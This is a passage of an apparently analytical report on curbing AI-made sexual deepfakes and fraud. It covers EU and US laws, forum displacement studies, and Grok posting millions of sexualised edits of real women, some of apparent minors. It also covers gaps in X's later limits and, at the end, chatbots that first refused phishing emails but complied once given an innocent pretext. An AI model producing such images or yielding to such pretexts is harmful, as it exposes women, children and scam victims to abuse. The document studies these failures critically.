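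On the first morning, nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy. Their main concession to the law seems to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that the person in the photo has consented. Users who lie still get the picture, so this works at best as a warning. It is difficult to test whether the sites have stronger safeguards, because researchers don't want to upload a real person's photo, and an operator can always say that its filter would have protected a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photos or set up a legal way to test them with real photos that volunteers donate.

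The ban's first day is very little evidence of what it will achieve. In October 2026 the ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU, about a sixth of their total. If the ban works, that share should fall over the coming months. Some of any fall will only reflect EU visitors using VPNs to appear to be elsewhere, so the worldwide total matters too.

National authorities have to enforce the ban, and they were not equally ready. Germany's network regulator had received more than 40 new positions for its work on the AI Act, while the Austrian Greens complained in a press release that Austria had not named an authority at all (Grüne, 2026). An operator with a company in Belize and no assets in Europe may ignore a fine, but Apple, Google and Meta can't ignore regulators so easily. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the day the ban began, the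 European Commission demanded to know how the three companies were stopping such apps from spreading on their platforms.

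## The closure of MrDeepfakes: a quasi-experiment

The EU's ban is too recent to evaluate, but the United States acted earlier. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, sending it to the president to sign. A week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed. Its operators blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn. Press reports linked the withdrawal to the bill, but nobody has confirmed it.

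Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single event and measured activity on three other forums before and after it. Posting of synthetic intimate images rose, and they concluded that users had mostly moved to other forums rather than stopped. The rise is well documented, but the evidence that the closure caused it is much weaker.

### From Reddit to MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes opened about a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum for people who made face-swapped pornography. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reported that Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, the same day it introduced a separate rule against involuntary pornography. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) describes MrDeepfakes as the largest public community for making and sharing deepfakes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and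 Zhang, 2026), which studies a forum without this restriction, reports that MrDeepfakes accepted only celebrities as targets.

The Reddit ban also led to one of the few studies that apply situational crime prevention directly to deepfakes. *Dealing with deepfakes* (Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli, 2021) adapted Clarke's 25 techniques for online platforms and used them to analyse 582 comments under Reddit's announcement. Commenters called the new rules sudden and poorly reasoned, and complained of inconsistent enforcement. Kikerpill and colleagues concluded that enforcement seemed to depend on press attention and money.

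Those complaints matter for the techniques that remove excuses, because a rule is unlikely to appeal to people's consciences if they expect the company to stop enforcing it once press attention fades. But the comments are opinions from people who chose to reply, and many may never have visited r/deepfakes. They can't show whether its members stopped making deepfakes or registered at the new site.

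### What the Take It Down Act punishes

The Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person is identifiable, that the picture is sexually explicit and not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Act does not criminalize making a fake of an adult and keeping it private. Of the 24 young people in Thorn's survey who had made deepfakes, 27% had kept the image to themselves. Other federal law covers fakes of minors.

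Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the Act's criminal ban took effect when the president signed it on 19 May 2025, while platforms had until 19 May 2026 to create a way for people to request removal. Platforms must then take an image down within 48 hours of a request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and runs a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. It also sent warning letters to 12 nudify companies, objecting that they give victims no way to request removal. The companies risk penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A company could presumably answer the objection by adding a request form while continuing to generate nude images of people.

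The heaviest sentence so far is a poor guide to the punishment for making a fake nude. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that James Strahler, a 38-year-old from Ohio, received 15 years in September 2026. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. Police had charged him with misdemeanours in January and April 2025, and women went on reporting harassment after each release. Arrest evidently did not deter him, and he was very different from a curious schoolboy.

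A more typical case came in May 2026, when prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men who allegedly posted fakes on adult sites. One of them had published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women since the day the ban took effect, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*). Each man faces up to two years in prison. If the allegations are true, the ban did not stop either man, and each posted for a year before his arrest.

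Authorities have also begun to seize sites. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized two domains, CFake.com and SOCFake.com. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, called this the first domain seizure under the Act in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. CFake had about 300,000 images, 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to French investigators cited in TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). French police arrested an alleged administrator in Nice. In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced the seizure of sites that had depicted 1,200 people in *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). Nobody appears to have measured where the users of these sites went.

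Strahler's case was under way when Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro stopped collecting data in September 2025, but his sentence, the Brooklyn charges and the seizures all came later. Their study measured the effect of a new law and a closed site when hardly anyone had faced prosecution under the Act.

### How a synthetic control works

To measure how the vote and the closure affected a forum's deepfake section, researchers need to estimate how many posts it would have had without them. The number of posts before the event is a poor estimate because the whole forum may have been growing. Using any single other section for comparison is also unreliable because that section may have its own trend. A synthetic control combines several other sections, weighted so that together they closely follow the deepfake section before the event. The procedure has four steps.

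1. Choose the treated series, such as weekly posts in the deepfake section, and a donor pool of sections that the event should not affect.
2. Find weights for the donors, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that make their weighted average match the treated series as closely as possible in the weeks before the event.
3. Keep those weights and calculate the same average for the weeks after the event. This is the estimate of what would have happened anyway.
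4. Subtract it from what did happen.

In symbols, for each week,

gap = actual posts − (w₁ × donor₁ + w₂ × donor₂ + …)

Suppose a deepfake section had 100 posts a week before the event, while two other sections had 80 and 140. Weighting those two by two-thirds and one-third gives an average of 100. After the event, they rise to 90 and 150, so their weighted average rises to 110. If the deepfake section then has 170 posts, the gap is 60 posts a week. A real analysis has to match the deepfake section across all the earlier weeks with one set of weights, which is far harder than matching a single number.

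The gap could still be due to chance. To check, researchers run placebo tests, repeating the procedure as if each donor were the treated section. For every section, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the typical gap in the example was 5 posts before the event and 60 after, the ratio is 3,600 ÷ 25 = 144. A high ratio means that a section matched its control closely before the event and diverged from it afterward. The p-value is the treated section's rank by this ratio divided by the number of sections. If it ranks first of 50, the p-value is 0.02. With only ten sections, the lowest possible p-value is 0.10, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold however large the gap is.

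### Posts on three other forums

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. They left two of the forums unnamed because publicity could bring them visitors.

Forum A is a large site for sharing sexual pictures and videos, with 2.7 million registered users. Its deepfake section is visible only to registered users and allows deepfakes only of adults who are well known enough to meet its criteria. The donors were the forum's other sections, such as those for professional models and cam performers. Forum B is an image site where users tag their own uploads. The treated categories were "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities", and the donors were 65 other categories. The third forum is 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where anonymous users ask others to find or make sexual pictures. The donors were 4chan's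 other adult boards.

In the table, the weekly average covers all 48 weeks and comes from the study's totals. The gap is the average weekly difference from the synthetic control after the House vote.

| Section | What they counted | Weekly average | Gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes | Posts | 1,570 | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | – | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
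| Forum B, "AI-generated" | Posts | 920 | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | – | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Forum B, "Fakes" | Posts | 220 | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Forum B, "Celebrities" | Posts | 490 | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | 10,340 | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro dropped the contributor counts for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" because no combination of donors closely matched them before the event.

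Forum A's deepfake section and forum B's "AI-generated" category clearly grew relative to the rest of their forums. "Fakes" and "Celebrities" showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the 4chan result as significant because its p-value is the lowest the test could give, but by the usual standard the result is only suggestive.

Posts on forum B can carry several tags, so the three rows can't be added to get a total. Users also choose the tags themselves, and some may have stopped using "Celebrities" once a law made that label risky. If the 65 missing celebrity posts a week were tagged "AI-generated" instead, the real increase in AI-generated posts would be 38 a week, not 103.

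### Did the closure cause the rise?

The gains look too large to consist of people who had left MrDeepfakes. The site had about 48,700 posts from 1,880 contributors over roughly seven years, or about 130 posts a week. Forum A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Forums A and B together gained about 122 newly active contributors a week, or some 2,800 over 23 weeks, more people than had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is rough, because the site may have been busier at the end, one of its handmade videos took far more work than an AI picture, and people who only watched there may have started posting elsewhere. But in studies of ordinary crime that could compare displacement with the reduction in crime, displacement was smaller on average, so a gain several times the size of the loss suggests another cause.

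The timing on forum A supports the same conclusion. Posts in its deepfake section broke from the trend in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before the House vote and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this by moving the event date back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. The average gap hardly changed (763 posts and 103 contributors a week), but the ratio used in the placebo test rose from 79 to 635 for posts and from 26 to 202 for contributors.

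They take this as a sign that the result is robust. It does confirm that activity on forum A rose and stayed high. But the much higher ratio means that the section followed its control closely until March and diverged from it then. No event in May can explain that. Users might have anticipated the US law, but it is hard to see why the prospect of a ban on posting would make people post more. And MrDeepfakes users could not have known in March that a provider would drop the site in May.

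Improvements in AI image generators would explain much of the pattern. A synthetic control assumes that other changes affect the donors in the same way. Better generators break that assumption because they make deepfakes easier to produce but don't help a donor section for pictures of professional models grow. They would also explain why forum B's "AI-generated" category grew while "Fakes" and "Celebrities" did not. MrDeepfakes dealt only in fake celebrities, so if its users had moved to forum B, those two categories should have grown too, unless the users avoided the labels.

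An outage complicates the 4chan comparison. The whole site was down from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after it came back. The donor boards went down too, so the control accounts for the outage itself, but not for any difference in how quickly boards recovered. The request board was below its control before the outage, overtook it after 28 April and kept rising through May. Requests delayed by the outage could explain part of the jump, but probably not 23 weeks of it. Civitai banned models of real people in the same weeks, which may have led people who could no longer download a model to ask for pictures instead. Also, 4chan's requests mostly concern private individuals, whom MrDeepfakes never allowed as targets.

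The same problem makes it difficult to rule out a benefit. If better tools would have added 900 posts a week to forum A, and the law and the closure together deterred 160, the study would still show a gain of about 740. It is therefore good evidence that posting on these forums did not collapse, but weak evidence about whether the two events had a moderate deterrent effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's conclusion that the events did not suppress activity overall goes further than this evidence supports.

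It also provides little evidence about the Act's image-removal requirement, since platforms had no duty to act on requests until almost eight months after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on any of the three forums. Now that the duty applies, its effect may vary by forum. Forum A seems to ignore removal requests, and its infrastructure appears to be in Belize. Forum B generally complies and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it won't host. On 4chan, posts disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could act on a complaint.

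Finally, the three forums are only part of the market. The study has no weekly count of the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed, or of activity in private Telegram and Discord groups. Visits to ten leading nudify websites rose by only 4% between that spring and October, so the strong growth on the forums did not occur everywhere. It is still unknown whether people made more or fewer synthetic intimate images in total after May 2025.

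### Forum posters and casual users

The people in this study are mostly a poor guide to the beginners friction is meant to stop. To count as a contributor on forum A, someone had to register, find a hidden section, meet its rules and upload a file. The theory of small obstacles predicts that such people will carry on after one site closes, as the core members of Kiwi Farms did. Some of MrDeepfakes' casual visitors, who watched but never posted, may have given up when the site closed in May 2025, but nobody tracked them.

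The users of the 4chan board are a closer match for unskilled actors, because they ask for pictures they can't make. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and found that 86% asked for a synthetic intimate image. Users often described the women in these requests as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Cui and colleagues collected about 80,000 posts from the same board over 41 days in early 2026. That is roughly 13,700 a week, against 10,340 in the earlier study, so the board does not seem to have shrunk in the first year of the criminal ban, although the two teams collected posts differently. Software identified 16,876 requests and classified three-quarters of them as concerning people who were not celebrities. It made this distinction correctly for 88 of 100 test images, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

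Cui and colleagues found that 22.6% of the requests received an image, while Medeiros and colleagues had found 0.4% on 4chan a few months before. Much of the difference probably comes from method. Cui and colleagues counted a request as answered if any synthetic image in the thread showed the same face, so one picture could answer several requests. But their software also missed unclear faces, and the labelling software in the earlier study tended to miss things as well. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two figures. Even at 22.6%, more than three in four requests fail. If each request had the same independent chance of success, someone who asked five times would have a 72% chance of getting at least one image. That figure is too high for someone whose first request failed because nobody wanted to work on the photo.

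The people who answer requests, known on the board as "wizards", supply the skill that the requesters lack, in effect replacing the ready-made tool. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five synthetic images or videos. Together they made 4,981 of the 24,105 the study found, about a fifth. One user made 780. The ten busiest made about 14% of the total, and the real concentration may be higher, because 91% of posts on the board are anonymous.

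Some of these providers post menus of sexual scenes. Others ask for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, and some use their free work to advertise paid commissions on Discord or Telegram. The five threads with the most requests all came from named providers, and requests peaked when the busiest provider opened a new thread. That suggests providers create demand as well as meeting it, though they may also open threads when the board is already busy.

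A forum that wanted to reduce this activity could therefore start by targeting a few dozen accounts. But 4chan doesn't require accounts, so a provider who lost his name could post anonymously. Of the 61 providers, 17 also gave practical advice in threads about hardware, how to train a model on a particular person, and similar matters, so others could eventually learn to take over.

A curious teenager would also have to find the request board, post a classmate's photo in public and perhaps tell a stranger who the classmate is. If app stores and search engines blocked the easy tools, some determined users and few casual ones would probably move to the board, but no study has tested this.

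Providers face bottlenecks too, such as graphics memory. A third of the material was video, mostly made with Wan, an open-weight model. The version that Cui and colleagues describe needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than many people's computers have. Image models need only about eight, and a guide linked on the board explains how to set one up to people with no knowledge of machine learning.

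A single public archive supplied 98.7% of the explicit add-on models shared on the board. Almost all the models in the archive came from Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had disappeared from the original site at least once but remained available from the archive. Deleting a model at its source therefore achieves little while the archive is running. Closing the archive would remove most of the board's current supply, at least until somebody uploaded the files elsewhere.

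## Grok's image limits: misuse before and after

On 4chan's request board, more than three in four requests for a synthetic intimate image fail. From 29 December 2025, people on X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for similar images, and Grok posted the edited picture in the same conversation. X began to restrict the feature eleven days later. The company had removed nearly every obstacle to this kind of misuse and then restored some of them, and because several groups were counting the images, misuse can be compared before and after the limits. But there was no comparison group, and X imposed the limits at the height of the publicity, so their effect is hard to isolate.

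### Four steps in one reply

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, sets out the four steps that making and spreading such a picture used to take. A person had to find a capable tool, such as a nudify site, get and upload a photo of the target, generate the fake in private, and then publish it somewhere else. Each step took effort, and the gap between making the picture and publishing it gave the person a chance to reconsider. The Issaquah students went through all four steps, using TikTok, Instagram, an app and Snapchat.

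X users could use Grok within a thread, which often already contained the photo they wanted to edit. Grok replied with a public post, so they could create and publish an image by typing a sentence. The feature was free within a daily limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

In terms of the decision rule, effort fell almost to zero and the reward probably rose, because the audience was already there and could include the woman in the photo. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the requests were typically comments under pictures that women had posted themselves, often in threads that grew steadily more vulgar. Some users asked Grok to place the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the background. Seeing others make such requests also gives people the excuse that everybody does it. Only the fact that each request appeared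 under the user's account name might have deterred people, and it evidently didn't deter many.

### Three million images in eleven days

Musk drew attention to the feature on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images on X in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times). The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

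The earlier nine days already included two days of one-click editing, so the feature alone did not produce the surge. Millions of people learned of it from Musk's posts and the news coverage. Nobody can separate the effect of easier editing from that of the publicity, although the publicity would have produced a much smaller surge if people had needed to find a nudify site.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, which drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised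 images of people who looked like children, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

The Center counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This broad definition would include Musk's own bikini picture. Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the Center did not look at the original photos or the prompts and did not determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million must therefore be people's edits of their own photos, or pictures of people who don't exist.

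Such cases were probably a minority. Fontana and colleagues later found 1,526 conversations in which Grok had granted a request for an intimate image, and the user wrote as if they were the person in the photo in only 57 of them. The two counts also agree well on women, since the Center's total includes almost 2 million images of them, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. By comparison, the forum MrDeepfakes held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. A bikini edit is usually less harmful than a pornographic video, but Grok made it available to people who would never have joined such a forum.

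### The limits, and what each left open

X and several governments acted within about two weeks of the launch.

| Date | Limit | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January (8 January in US accounts) | Only paying subscribers can have the Grok account on X make or edit images | Subscribers can still undress people, and the separate Grok app and website stay free |
| By mid-January | Indonesia and Malaysia restrict Grok or X, and the Philippines moves to do so | Users in all other countries |
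| 14 January | The Grok account no longer edits real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers | Other kinds of outfit, and the app and website |
| 14 January | X blocks all its users from generating real people in swimwear or underwear where that is illegal | Countries without such a law |

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* explained that the rules differed depending on whether a user tagged the Grok account or opened the Grok tab inside X. Later that week X promised to extend the geographical block to the Grok app, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. Quartz reported that 28 advocacy groups had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but the stores kept them.

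Reporters quickly found gaps in the new limits. Conger and colleagues noted that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A reporter from The Verge uploaded photos of himself, and Grok undressed him for free in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which didn't require an account (Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*). In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after the January changes, and it still produced sexualised images of people who the reporters said had not consented. It also edited photos that reporters had said showed abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

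The app and website were also more permissive than X had ever been. On 20 January, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that they could produce full nudity and sexual acts, far beyond what the Grok account posted on X. The limits therefore mainly affected the mildest and most public form of the misuse. That was still useful because public humiliation was part of the harm, but anyone who wanted a more explicit picture could make one for free on the same company's app or website.

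### Why 65% and 3% do not make a trend

Only the non-profit AI Forensics applied roughly the same measure before and after the limits. Its first report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. *Grok Unleashed Updated* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January.

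Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March, using ten purpose-made accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times. They gathered 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, of which 50,041 could still be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to request an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 in which users wrote as if the photo showed themselves, the figure is 2.94%.

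| Study | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | People in swimwear, underwear or sexual poses | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Under 10% of images |
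| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | Confirmed requests for an intimate image of a real person that Grok granted | 3% of conversations with an image |

The Center's 65% and Fontana and colleagues' 3% measure different things, so they don't show how far misuse fell. The Center counted images, including any realistic picture of a person in swimwear, whoever had asked for it. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, and only those with an explicit request, a real person and a result that met the request. Their human check alone lowered the rate from 5.3% to 3%. The users had also changed, because by February only subscribers could use the feature.

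The share of images that are sexualised also can't show how much a paywall reduces their number. If free and paying users make the same mix of pictures, 65% of them sexualised, a paywall that stops everyone but subscribers might cut the number of sexualised pictures by three-quarters and leave the share at 65%. Verified users made 22% of Grok's images on X before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics. If they went on making the same number and few new people subscribed, the paywall alone would have cut the total by 78%. If the share of people in minimal attire then dropped from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would have fallen by about 96%. This calculation is rough because nobody published the number of images after 9 January. Conger and colleagues say only that the paywall reduced it "significantly".

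The Institute and the Delft team seem to disagree about the weeks after that. The Institute thought that Grok "appears to have stopped producing the requested content". The Delft team, Fontana and colleagues, found such images repeatedly throughout their five weeks, and on one day they appeared in just over 6% of image conversations. Their evidence is stronger because they compared pictures before and after editing in a large sample, while the Institute mainly counted requests.

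The types of request help to explain the difference. X named bikinis in its block, but only 5.2% of the successful requests involved swimwear. Users more often asked for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit (54%) or for more skin (60%). Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of edit, such as a costume and a new pose. Many of these edits look harmless on their own, and a filter that looks for forbidden words will miss them. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation and the finished picture before Grok posts it. However, 42% of the successful requests asked Grok to remove clothing or bare more of the body, so the block also failed on some fairly plain requests.

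### Publicity faded as well

The Institute found more than 428,000 posts from 1 November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most date from the end of December to 11 January, when media attention peaked. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

The search evidently missed most requests, because Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in just nine days, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the total. Daily requests fell by almost 60% between February and March. X introduced its main limits in January, so they could have caused this later fall only gradually, as users learned that Grok refused. Boredom is at least as likely a cause, since the bikini requests had been a fad.

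The first fall is easier to attribute to X's limits. Interest was still high on 9 January, yet the number of images dropped when the paywall went up. A fad might end in a few days, but ending on the day free users lost access would be a coincidence. The limits therefore probably caused most of the immediate drop in images on X. The low number of requests in March reflects some mixture of the limits and lost interest.

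The timing of the second limit, a block on undressing edits, is less clear. X announced it on the evening of 14 January, but AI Forensics measured the fall to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. Either X had switched the block on before announcing it, or the subscribers who remained had been making fewer such pictures all along.

Two comparisons could separate these effects. X has the data for both, but nobody appears to have published them. Subscribers kept their access on 9 January, so a change in their requests after that date would reflect publicity or the fear of being identified, and a further drop on 14 January would point to the block. The geographical block would allow a similar comparison between countries where such images are illegal and countries where they are not.

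### Payment as identification, or as a sale

DW reports that X limited image editing to subscribers to prevent anonymous users from misusing it, and X called the paywall an "extra layer of protection". The idea is sound in principle because subscribers have usually left payment details that X or the police can use to identify them, and a parent may see the charge.

AI Forensics wrote that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability", and D. Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. X had a commercial interest in the images. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, reported the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

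The charge that X only wanted to sell access best fits the period from 9 to 14 January, when subscribers could still get Grok to undress women in images. It is hard to reconcile with the block being extended to subscribers on 14 January. But later cases also count against the idea that a paywall deters misuse by making users identifiable. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the 170 who asked more than once accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine users made a fifth of the total, or about 34 cases each, in a sample that covers only part of Grok's activity. They were presumably all subscribers whose payment details X or an app store held, yet they were able to repeat the offence in public.

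Identifying users raises their perceived risk only if they expect someone to act on the information. X's users had been posting their requests publicly under their own account names since December, and the number of requests still grew. Suspending those nine accounts early and publicly might have prevented up to a fifth of the later cases and shown other subscribers that X was watching.

The paywall probably worked mainly by charging money, which still matters for unsophisticated actors, many of whom would not pay to play a joke on a stranger. The concentration of requests among repeat users also fits the theory that small obstacles deter all but the most committed people, although nobody has published how concentrated requests were before the paywall.

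### Where the users went

No study followed Grok's users to other tools. The available evidence concerns movement within Grok itself, which was easy because the app and website were free and ran on the same company's technology. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. The article also quotes a member of a Telegram group for trading tips on making fakes with Grok. He complained that so many public requests would "destroy grok fakes" and wanted them kept to private groups. Users like him had an incentive to leave X before any limit came into force.

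In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that people were still making and hosting such images with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. The creations that WIRED analysed included full nudity and sex acts and showed celebrities and at least one politician. WIRED looked only at creations that users had made public, so its findings don't show how many images people made in private, or whether that number rose after January.

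Between December and February, X also sent 1.3 million visits to the ten largest nudify sites that the Institute studied, more than any other social network except YouTube. This three-month total can't show whether visits increased when free users lost access to Grok.

There is reason to think that most of the January users did not go looking for another tool. Grok posted about 35,000 images a day just before Musk's posts and almost 490,000 a day afterwards. Nudify sites were already available and cheap, but most of these people had presumably not been using them. They joined in when a free tool appeared in front of them with an audience, which nudify sites do not provide. If so, the limits permanently prevented a great many images and moved a smaller number of more explicit ones into private use. This is an inference, and some people who learned from the episode that AI can undress a photo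 may have used that knowledge later.

### What regulators and X have done since

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later it called X's new block "a welcome development" but kept the case open. The investigation concerns the spread of the images on X because the Online Safety Act restricts Ofcom's power to act on images that standalone chatbots create, as Ofcom explained in MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The free app, the largest gap in X's own limits, was therefore largely outside the British case too.

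Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom got X to close a gap that let unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography, but noted that the gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had met targets agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reported posts more quickly. Quick reviews matter because the Institute could still find sexualised Grok images from December on X in late March.

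On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court banned Grok from digitally undressing residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent. The case was brought by Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that works against online sexual abuse. The companies pointed to their terms of service and technical measures, but Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of an undressed person shortly before the hearing, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*. The court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could use it to make illegal images, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, and PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that this cap applies to each of three companies.

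Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban in effect applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives. But WIRED was still finding sexual deepfakes on Grok ten weeks later. Although the people shown may not have lived in the Netherlands, the ruling had not led xAI to stop such images everywhere.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". It also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.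 If X had assessed the feature before launch, it could have launched it with the January limits in place.

Outsiders still need data from X to settle most of these questions. The Delft team requested access under the same EU law in late 2025, but X refused, so the team used its ten accounts instead. Since 2 December, the EU's ban on nudification has also covered the Grok app, which was largely outside the British case. If xAI complies, the number of such images made in the app should fall too, but only the company can count them.

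## Fraud, hacking and voice cloning: forum studies and case reports

A filter can detect that Grok has undressed a woman in a picture, but a fraudulent email has no such visible sign. A real landlord could also write "Please confirm your bank details by Friday", and much the same code can back up a photo library or steal one. A safeguard on text or code therefore has to assess the user's intent, which the user can hide by lying or by asking for one harmless piece at a time.

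Unlike most pupils who make fake nudes, scammers want money and will keep trying, so small obstacles should do less to stop them. But many scams earn very little per person approached. A hypothetical scammer who sends 10,000 messages a week and makes $300 earns three cents a message. If bans and blocked requests cost him one cent a message, he loses a third of his income, however determined he is.

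### Obstacles in chatbots and voice tools

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, limit how much each account can do, and ban accounts that break the rules. Some also filter incoming requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocks requests for help with mass data theft or with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the company uses a Cyber Verification Program for requests that could come from either attackers or defenders, so that security professionals can keep using the models.

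Refusals alone were a weak obstacle in 2025. For *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* (2025), Reuters reporters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding asked six leading chatbots for emails that would trick older people. Some refused at first, then complied once the reporters gave an innocent reason. In an earlier trial by Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Someone who can't write a convincing email can therefore use AI to get one that works as well as an expert's.

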